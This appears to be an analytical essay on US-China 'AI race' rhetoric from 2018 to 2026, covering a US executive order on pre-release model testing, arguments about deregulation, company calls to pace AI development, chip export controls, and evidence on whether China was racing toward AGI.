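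On June 2, Trump signed an order that *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) described as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change was that the government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Some industry officials had wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention China.

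So the episode delayed the scheme by 12 days and cut the maximum review period by two-thirds. That could matter to a hospital that needs time to patch its software before hackers get hold of a powerful new model. But the scheme was voluntary from the start, and both versions said it created no licensing requirement. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) considered the draft about as modest as a federal measure on advanced AI could be.

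Frazier and Rozenshtein also took the case against a 90-day review seriously. A laboratory that joins releases its model later than one that doesn't, and government testers might struggle to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security benefit was worth the delay. They expected that without an orderly process, officials would make rules in a panic after the first serious attack.

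### Race framing as an argument against regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, used the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind these campaigns, that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He asked whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promised, setting aside whether "arms race" was the right term. He argued that deregulation would do so only if three assumptions held, and that all three were wrong.

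The first is that a country can turn extra speed into a lasting lead. Abiri cited figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safety rules gains only a brief advantage.

A supporter of deregulation could use the same evidence to argue that, with a gap of only 2%, the United States must not delay. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues leads to a similar result, since a leader gives up more safety when its lead is small. Abiri's point is stronger against people who promise that a short burst of deregulation will settle the contest than against those who expect to keep racing indefinitely.

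The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri answered that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that investors often prefer regulated markets. Much of the research he drew on is about environmental rules, which one review found generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. A factory can keep selling its old products while it develops a cleaner process, but an AI company that has to wait 90 days to release a model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

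The third assumption is that being ahead in AI without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri expected deregulation to leave countries more exposed to hacking and mass-produced misinformation in the near term. Later, AI could help small groups make biological weapons if governments had dropped measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, countries racing to AGI might deploy systems they couldn't control. Danzig made a similar argument in *Technology Roulette*, that a country can be superior to its rivals and still be unsafe.

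Biological weapons are the hardest of the three risks for supporters of the Regulation Sacrifice to answer. Having a better AI model than China doesn't protect a country from a terrorist who uses an American one. But supporters could stop counting DNA screening as a burden and keep the rest of their argument. Abiri therefore makes a stronger case that some rules are worth having in a race than that all of them are.

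Abiri also thought the Regulation Sacrifice persisted because it was useful to companies that wanted freedom from oversight and to politicians who wanted a simple story. If that is right, race talk gave them a respectable argument against rules they already opposed, and it may have helped them win.

### Rules and restraint while race talk was loud

Companies often have enough reason to fight regulation without any foreign rival. Testing costs money, and a late release can lose customers. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with new rules there. That dispute was about the cost and difficulty of complying with the law.

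Governments and companies also created many of their safety measures while race talk was common, which suggests that such talk did not reliably prevent them. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Anthropic had published a policy that September on what safeguards it would need as its models became more capable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months.

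The Biden administration fits poorly with a simple version of the critics' prediction. According to Transformer, Axios reporters later wrote that every background conversation with its senior officials "came back to China". Yet the administration made developers share their test results. Like the National Security Commission on AI before them, these officials believed in a race and still wanted safeguards. They focused much of their effort on slowing China, which didn't require them to weaken rules at home.

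Some testing also survived the repeal of Biden's order. The American safety institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2026 the department announced agreements with leading laboratories to test models before release, and Axios reported that leading models already went through voluntary testing there. But a voluntary agreement is weaker than a legal duty because a developer can withdraw when testing becomes inconvenient. CAISI's staff also sometimes lacked the classified information or hacking expertise they needed, according to Kahn.

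In 2026 some of the strongest calls for restraint came from inside the companies. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. In September, Leicht and Singer warned in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that AI was moving faster than most institutions, including governments, could follow.

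Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown that month and proposed legislation in November. In the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he asked for:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing;
- evaluators inside the laboratories;
- government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

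Amodei opposed a general pause and had been one of the most influential advocates of staying ahead of China. In an earlier essay, he described a strategy in which democracies would develop AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to advanced chips. His 2026 proposals are therefore good evidence that someone can believe in a race and still want binding rules. They are weaker evidence that the companies were being careful, since a developer that feels able to slow down by itself has less need to ask for a law.

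Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

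### Inside the laboratories

The American government weakened its rules on AI, and officials and lobbyists often used the race to justify this. There is much less evidence that fear of China made developers test their own systems less carefully.

One reason is that their closest competitors were usually American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the race to AGI that existed in practice was mainly between US-based companies. Their executives might still tell Congress that the enemy is China, because that is a better argument for lighter rules.

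Developers also sometimes limited who could use their models. Anthropic gave Mythos only to the government and selected organizations, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking abilities, to approved partners. Both companies gave up some sales while politicians were demanding that America stay ahead. But they did so because they were worried about hackers, and a limited release is weak evidence of how thoroughly they had checked the models for other dangers.

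The strongest claim that race talk has lowered standards is about military AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued that developers used a supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk, and that they gave established engineering terms such as "safety case" (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use) much looser meanings. A company could then report that it had done its safety work without meeting the standards engineers apply to aircraft or nuclear plants.

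Khlaaf and Myers West compared this with the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop formal limits on the risks of nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He suggested that the risk should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level people accept in everyday life. The comparison suggests that a country can set strict limits even in a real arms race, though Starr's limits were for power stations, not weapons. The comparison also includes no example of a company dropping an AI test because of China.

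The most direct evidence that race talk weakened safety rules would be company records containing a release plan that set aside eight weeks for testing and a later message from a manager who cut it to four because a Chinese company had just released a strong model. Investigators would also need to know which tests, if any, the company dropped, because better tools can shorten testing without making it less thorough.

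Researchers could also compare how long American laboratories tested similar models before and after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and before and after a major American release. If testing became shorter only after R1, fear of China would be a likely cause. If it became shorter after both, the cause would more likely be competition in general, and changing how people talk about China would do little to fix the problem.

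Outsiders can't make this comparison without detailed testing records, which companies seldom publish. Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside the laboratories, and they could collect these records. The order that Trump revoked on the day R1 came out had required developers to give the government some of the same information.

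## Whether race talk drew China into a race

The critics' second prediction was that talk of a race would be self-fulfilling. Officials in Beijing would hear it, conclude that the United States was racing, and start racing too. Allen's meetings in 2018 had shown that they were listening, which is only the first of those three steps.

The answer depends on which race people mean. In 2018, most American race talk was about AI in general. Talk of a race to AGI spread among senior officials in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two years later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues noted.

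### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had co-written the first critique in 2018, challenged this newer story in "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He wrote the paper in 2025, and Rangeley and Fairfax published it in 2026 as a chapter of their book *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he wrote that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he didn't think China was trying to win this one. He added that many of the story's promoters stood to gain from it.

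The 2018 paper was more cautious about the facts. It granted that race rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, and its warning applied whether or not anyone was racing. The newer paper says that China isn't racing, which is easier to disprove. Good evidence of a secret Chinese AGI program would refute that claim but not the 2018 warning.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also described the danger of disagreement about the stakes. Some officials expect superintelligence soon, while others think it is a fantasy and see AI as an ordinary strategic technology. He asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bomb could do. But he observed that the two groups may support some of the same policies, since both want to stay ahead. Correcting the fiction about AGI might therefore change American policy less than he would like.

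Edelman, a participant in a discussion published as Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), disagreed that the race is mainly an American idea. He said that people in both countries use race talk to get what they want. He thought Americans did so more, but that the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China". China's 2017 plan, which called AI a new focus of international competition, supports him. It doesn't contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim, because its main targets are about leading in AI, not reaching superintelligence first.

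### Evidence that China was not racing to AGI

Chinese policy documents are the best support for that narrower claim. The government's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to get factories, hospitals and other organizations to use AI, mostly to help the economy and cope with an aging population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even that may be a weaker commitment than it seems, because the Chinese term translated as "general artificial intelligence" is closer to "general-purpose AI".

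The government's actions fit these documents. A state determined to build AGI first would probably gather its scarce chips in a few places, and Transformer found no concerted effort to do this. Chinese developers also had much less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of the leading companies, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Bank of China did announce 1 trillion yuan, but that was for all of AI and robotics, and American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

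In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was near. The advisers thought current methods were a promising step but probably not enough. Some prominent scientists agreed, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He argued that true AGI would need a body that could act in the physical world.

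China's 2017 AI targets look modest in hindsight. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* compared the goal for 2030, an industry worth about $190 billion in today's money, with a forecast of $827 billion for the world market that year. Meeting the target would give China less than a quarter of that market. Market share is weak evidence of military aims, but someone who expected AGI to transform the world economy would be unlikely to have set the target so low.

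This evidence has two weaknesses. The first is that a government can keep its most important project secret by leaving it out of a published plan, and CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* warned that advances in AI might take forms that outsiders don't recognize. An American analyst looking for a giant data center could miss a Chinese program built around robots or brain research. But Rendall and colleagues saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

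The second weakness is harder to deal with. China may be holding back because it lacks the means to race, and from outside that looks much the same as not wanting to. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributed Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress, such as efficiency and adoption, both to Beijing's policy and to constraints on the industry. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on computing power.

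### Evidence that it might be starting

Chinese companies have been more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In late September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive gave a speech in front of a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reported that the company's stock rose to historic levels. CSET noted that the speech challenged the common view that China cares only about practical uses of AI. But the speech was also good for Alibaba's shareholders, so it is weak evidence of a national plan.

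By late 2026 such talk had spread to Chinese companies. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". His impression was that Chinese companies had started to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. The difference matters because the case for racing whatever the risks depends on the belief that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, and a company can expect AI to do most office work without believing that.

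In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may reflect only the journal's view, and it didn't call for a slowdown. Officials who take superintelligence seriously could become more careful or decide that China must have it first.

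Chinese models were also close behind American ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had set the global standard for open models, which anyone can download and run. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at about 3%, which it called the lowest on record, but China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting a small gap. Graham Allison had predicted in 2019 that China would catch up in about five years and then quickly pull ahead. If China Daily's figure is right, China had nearly caught up after seven years.

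A small gap between American and Chinese models shows that Chinese laboratories are capable, but it doesn't show what they are trying to do. Their open releases are a reason to doubt that they are racing for a decisive strategic advantage. The Pentagon can download these models as easily as the Chinese army can, and a government that expected the next model to decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to let a company give it away. If Beijing started blocking such releases, that would be a more worrying sign than more speeches about superintelligence.

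### The chip controls of October 2022

The American export controls of October 2022 are the hardest test of the prediction. They restricted the sale of the most advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support to China, and the United States tightened them in 2023 and 2024. If race talk led to the controls, and the controls led China to compete harder, then the talk helped create a rivalry indirectly, through policy.

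Some evidence supports the first link. The NSCAI commissioners, who wrote of "winning" the AI competition, asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. According to Transformer, the Biden administration's strategy came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Besides Jason Matheny, the people behind the controls included Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers.

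The timing complicates this account. Transformer also wrote that key officials became increasingly worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out, at least a month after the first controls. The fear of losing a race to AGI may therefore explain the later rounds better than the first. The US government had already restricted sales to individual Chinese companies such as ZTE, and officials could want to keep advanced chips from a military rival without ever having thought about AGI.

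On the second link, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, cited earlier research suggesting that the controls had made China more self-reliant. They then measured Chinese developers' response, partly by counting "forks", the copies that programmers make of a software project to build on. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of language model projects rose by 0.143 per project associated with China, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 per project associated with the United States, or about one every 19 months. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power.

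After 2022, Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules.

Jin and colleagues described an association, not a proven effect. Chinese developers might have turned to open models anyway because they were cheap and improving. The five-year plan that began in 2016 had already made self-reliance a national priority. The controls more likely strengthened that policy than created it, much as the 2018 restrictions on ZTE had.

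Critics of race framing can say that by treating China as a rival in a race, the United States made it a more capable and independent one. Supporters of the controls can reply that China would have sought independence anyway, and that without the controls it would have had far more computing power to pursue AGI. Both could be right, in which case fear of a race helped produce a policy that made China more determined to compete in chips but left it with less computing power to pursue AGI.

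### The loosening under Trump

President Trump's advisers kept the language of a race but drew a different conclusion. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If the race is not toward imminent AGI, denying China chips makes less sense. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. By December 2025, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

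Race framing has thus served as an argument both for withholding chips and for selling them. The two administrations differed in their view of AGI. This difference fits the idea that fear of an AGI race had helped keep the controls tight, but Nvidia's hard lobbying to sell chips is a simpler explanation that also fits. Rendall and colleagues took the loosening of the controls as a sign that the American government wasn't consistently racing either.

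Despite the loosening, the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 on remote access to advanced American AI technology. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) said that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. If the figure is roughly right, China had more computing power than the rules were meant to allow, which makes it a little more likely that its failure to pool that power in an AGI project was a choice.

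### What the two governments could still discuss

The two governments talked while the restrictions were in force. They would have had little to discuss if race talk had turned AI into a purely zero-sum contest.

| Period | Chip policy | Talks and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls | |
| 2023–2024 | Tighter controls | First official talks on AI, in Geneva (May 2024); Biden and Xi agree that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) |
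| 2025 | H200 sales allowed under conditions (December) | A new Chinese AI safety association proposes international cooperation (February) |
| 2026 | Rule on remote access (November) | Trump says he and Xi agree on "joint guardrails" (November) |

The agreement on nuclear weapons resembles the promise the NSCAI commissioners wanted in 2021. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 produced something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account added little detail, so the "joint guardrails" might be anything from a treaty to a symbolic gesture.

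Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement, and a promise of guardrails is not yet such an agreement. But cooperation on safety may not need one. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety cooperation even if it neither trusts China nor slows down.

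Rivalry did close off some opportunities. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke pointed out that the international network of AI safety institutes had left out Chinese institutions, and that the US government had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to the academy. China reportedly warned leading AI researchers and executives not to travel to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be used as bargaining chips.

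One anecdote comes closest to showing that words alone had an effect. Samm Sacks, the New America fellow, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is a single remark, but it suggests that American race talk can weaken the case for caution in Beijing without starting a race there.

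Chinese officials have also learned to use criticism of race talk. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that in September 2026, after American AI leaders warned of catastrophe, Beijing rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who objected to a winner-takes-all view of AI. The experts may well believe this, but China would also benefit if Americans stopped worrying about its progress and sold it more chips.

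### Eight years of race talk and no race to AGI

The evidence so far suggests that the Chinese government wasn't racing to AGI, at least until late 2026, which counts against claims that such a race was already under way. There has been no sign of the Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that Sam Altman reportedly described in 2017.

China's restraint is also evidence against a strong version of the critics' prediction, that talk of a race would soon create one. Eight years should have been enough. The critics can't cite this restraint to show that there was no race and also claim that talk of one quickly started it.

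The critics can reply that the 2018 paper said talk could start a race, not that it would do so by a certain date. They can also say that race talk about AGI should be tested over less than eight years, because it only became common in Washington after ChatGPT. Both points are reasonable, but a prediction with no deadline is hard to prove wrong. The same problem affects the essays in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), published at Cambridge in June. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarized their view that race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. The contributors, who include the historian of war Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro, have wide experience of how governments think. But someone who holds this view still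 has to say what China would do differently if race talk were causing a race.

A better reply is that race talk works only on governments that want the prize. The earlier example of two governments choosing whether to race gave a country 0 for holding back while its rival raced, because it assumed that coming second was a disaster. Suppose Beijing thinks AGI is decades away and that holding back would cost it little for now. Its payoffs might then be:

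| Beijing's choice | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 2 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

On these numbers, Beijing does better by holding back even if it is certain that the Americans are racing. This could explain why so much talk of a race had so little effect. It is not very reassuring, though. If Chinese leaders become convinced that AGI is close and that the winner takes everything, the 2 in the top right falls back towards 0, and their beliefs about American intentions start to matter. Rendall and colleagues worried that China might feel compelled to race if the story took hold. The *Qiushi* article and the boasts of Chinese laboratories could be early signs of this change. They could equally be a response to rapid progress in AI, which would have impressed Beijing even if no American had mentioned a race.

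National security analysts can fairly reply that most of them never claimed China was racing to AGI. Horowitz and Allison worried about armies, industries and surveillance, and China has competed hard in all three. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin accepted that the competition and the risks were real, but thought a strategy built around a decisive race to AGI could produce results far worse than the threat. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described a China intent on using AI throughout its economy, under state control, and still called this a "war for AI supremacy".

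Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke agreed that some rivalry was inevitable. The remaining disagreement is about how to respond. If China is trying to put AI into every factory and hospital, the United States might respond by training more engineers or helping its own companies adopt AI. A California laboratory that skips a month of safety tests to reach AGI sooner doesn't help with either.
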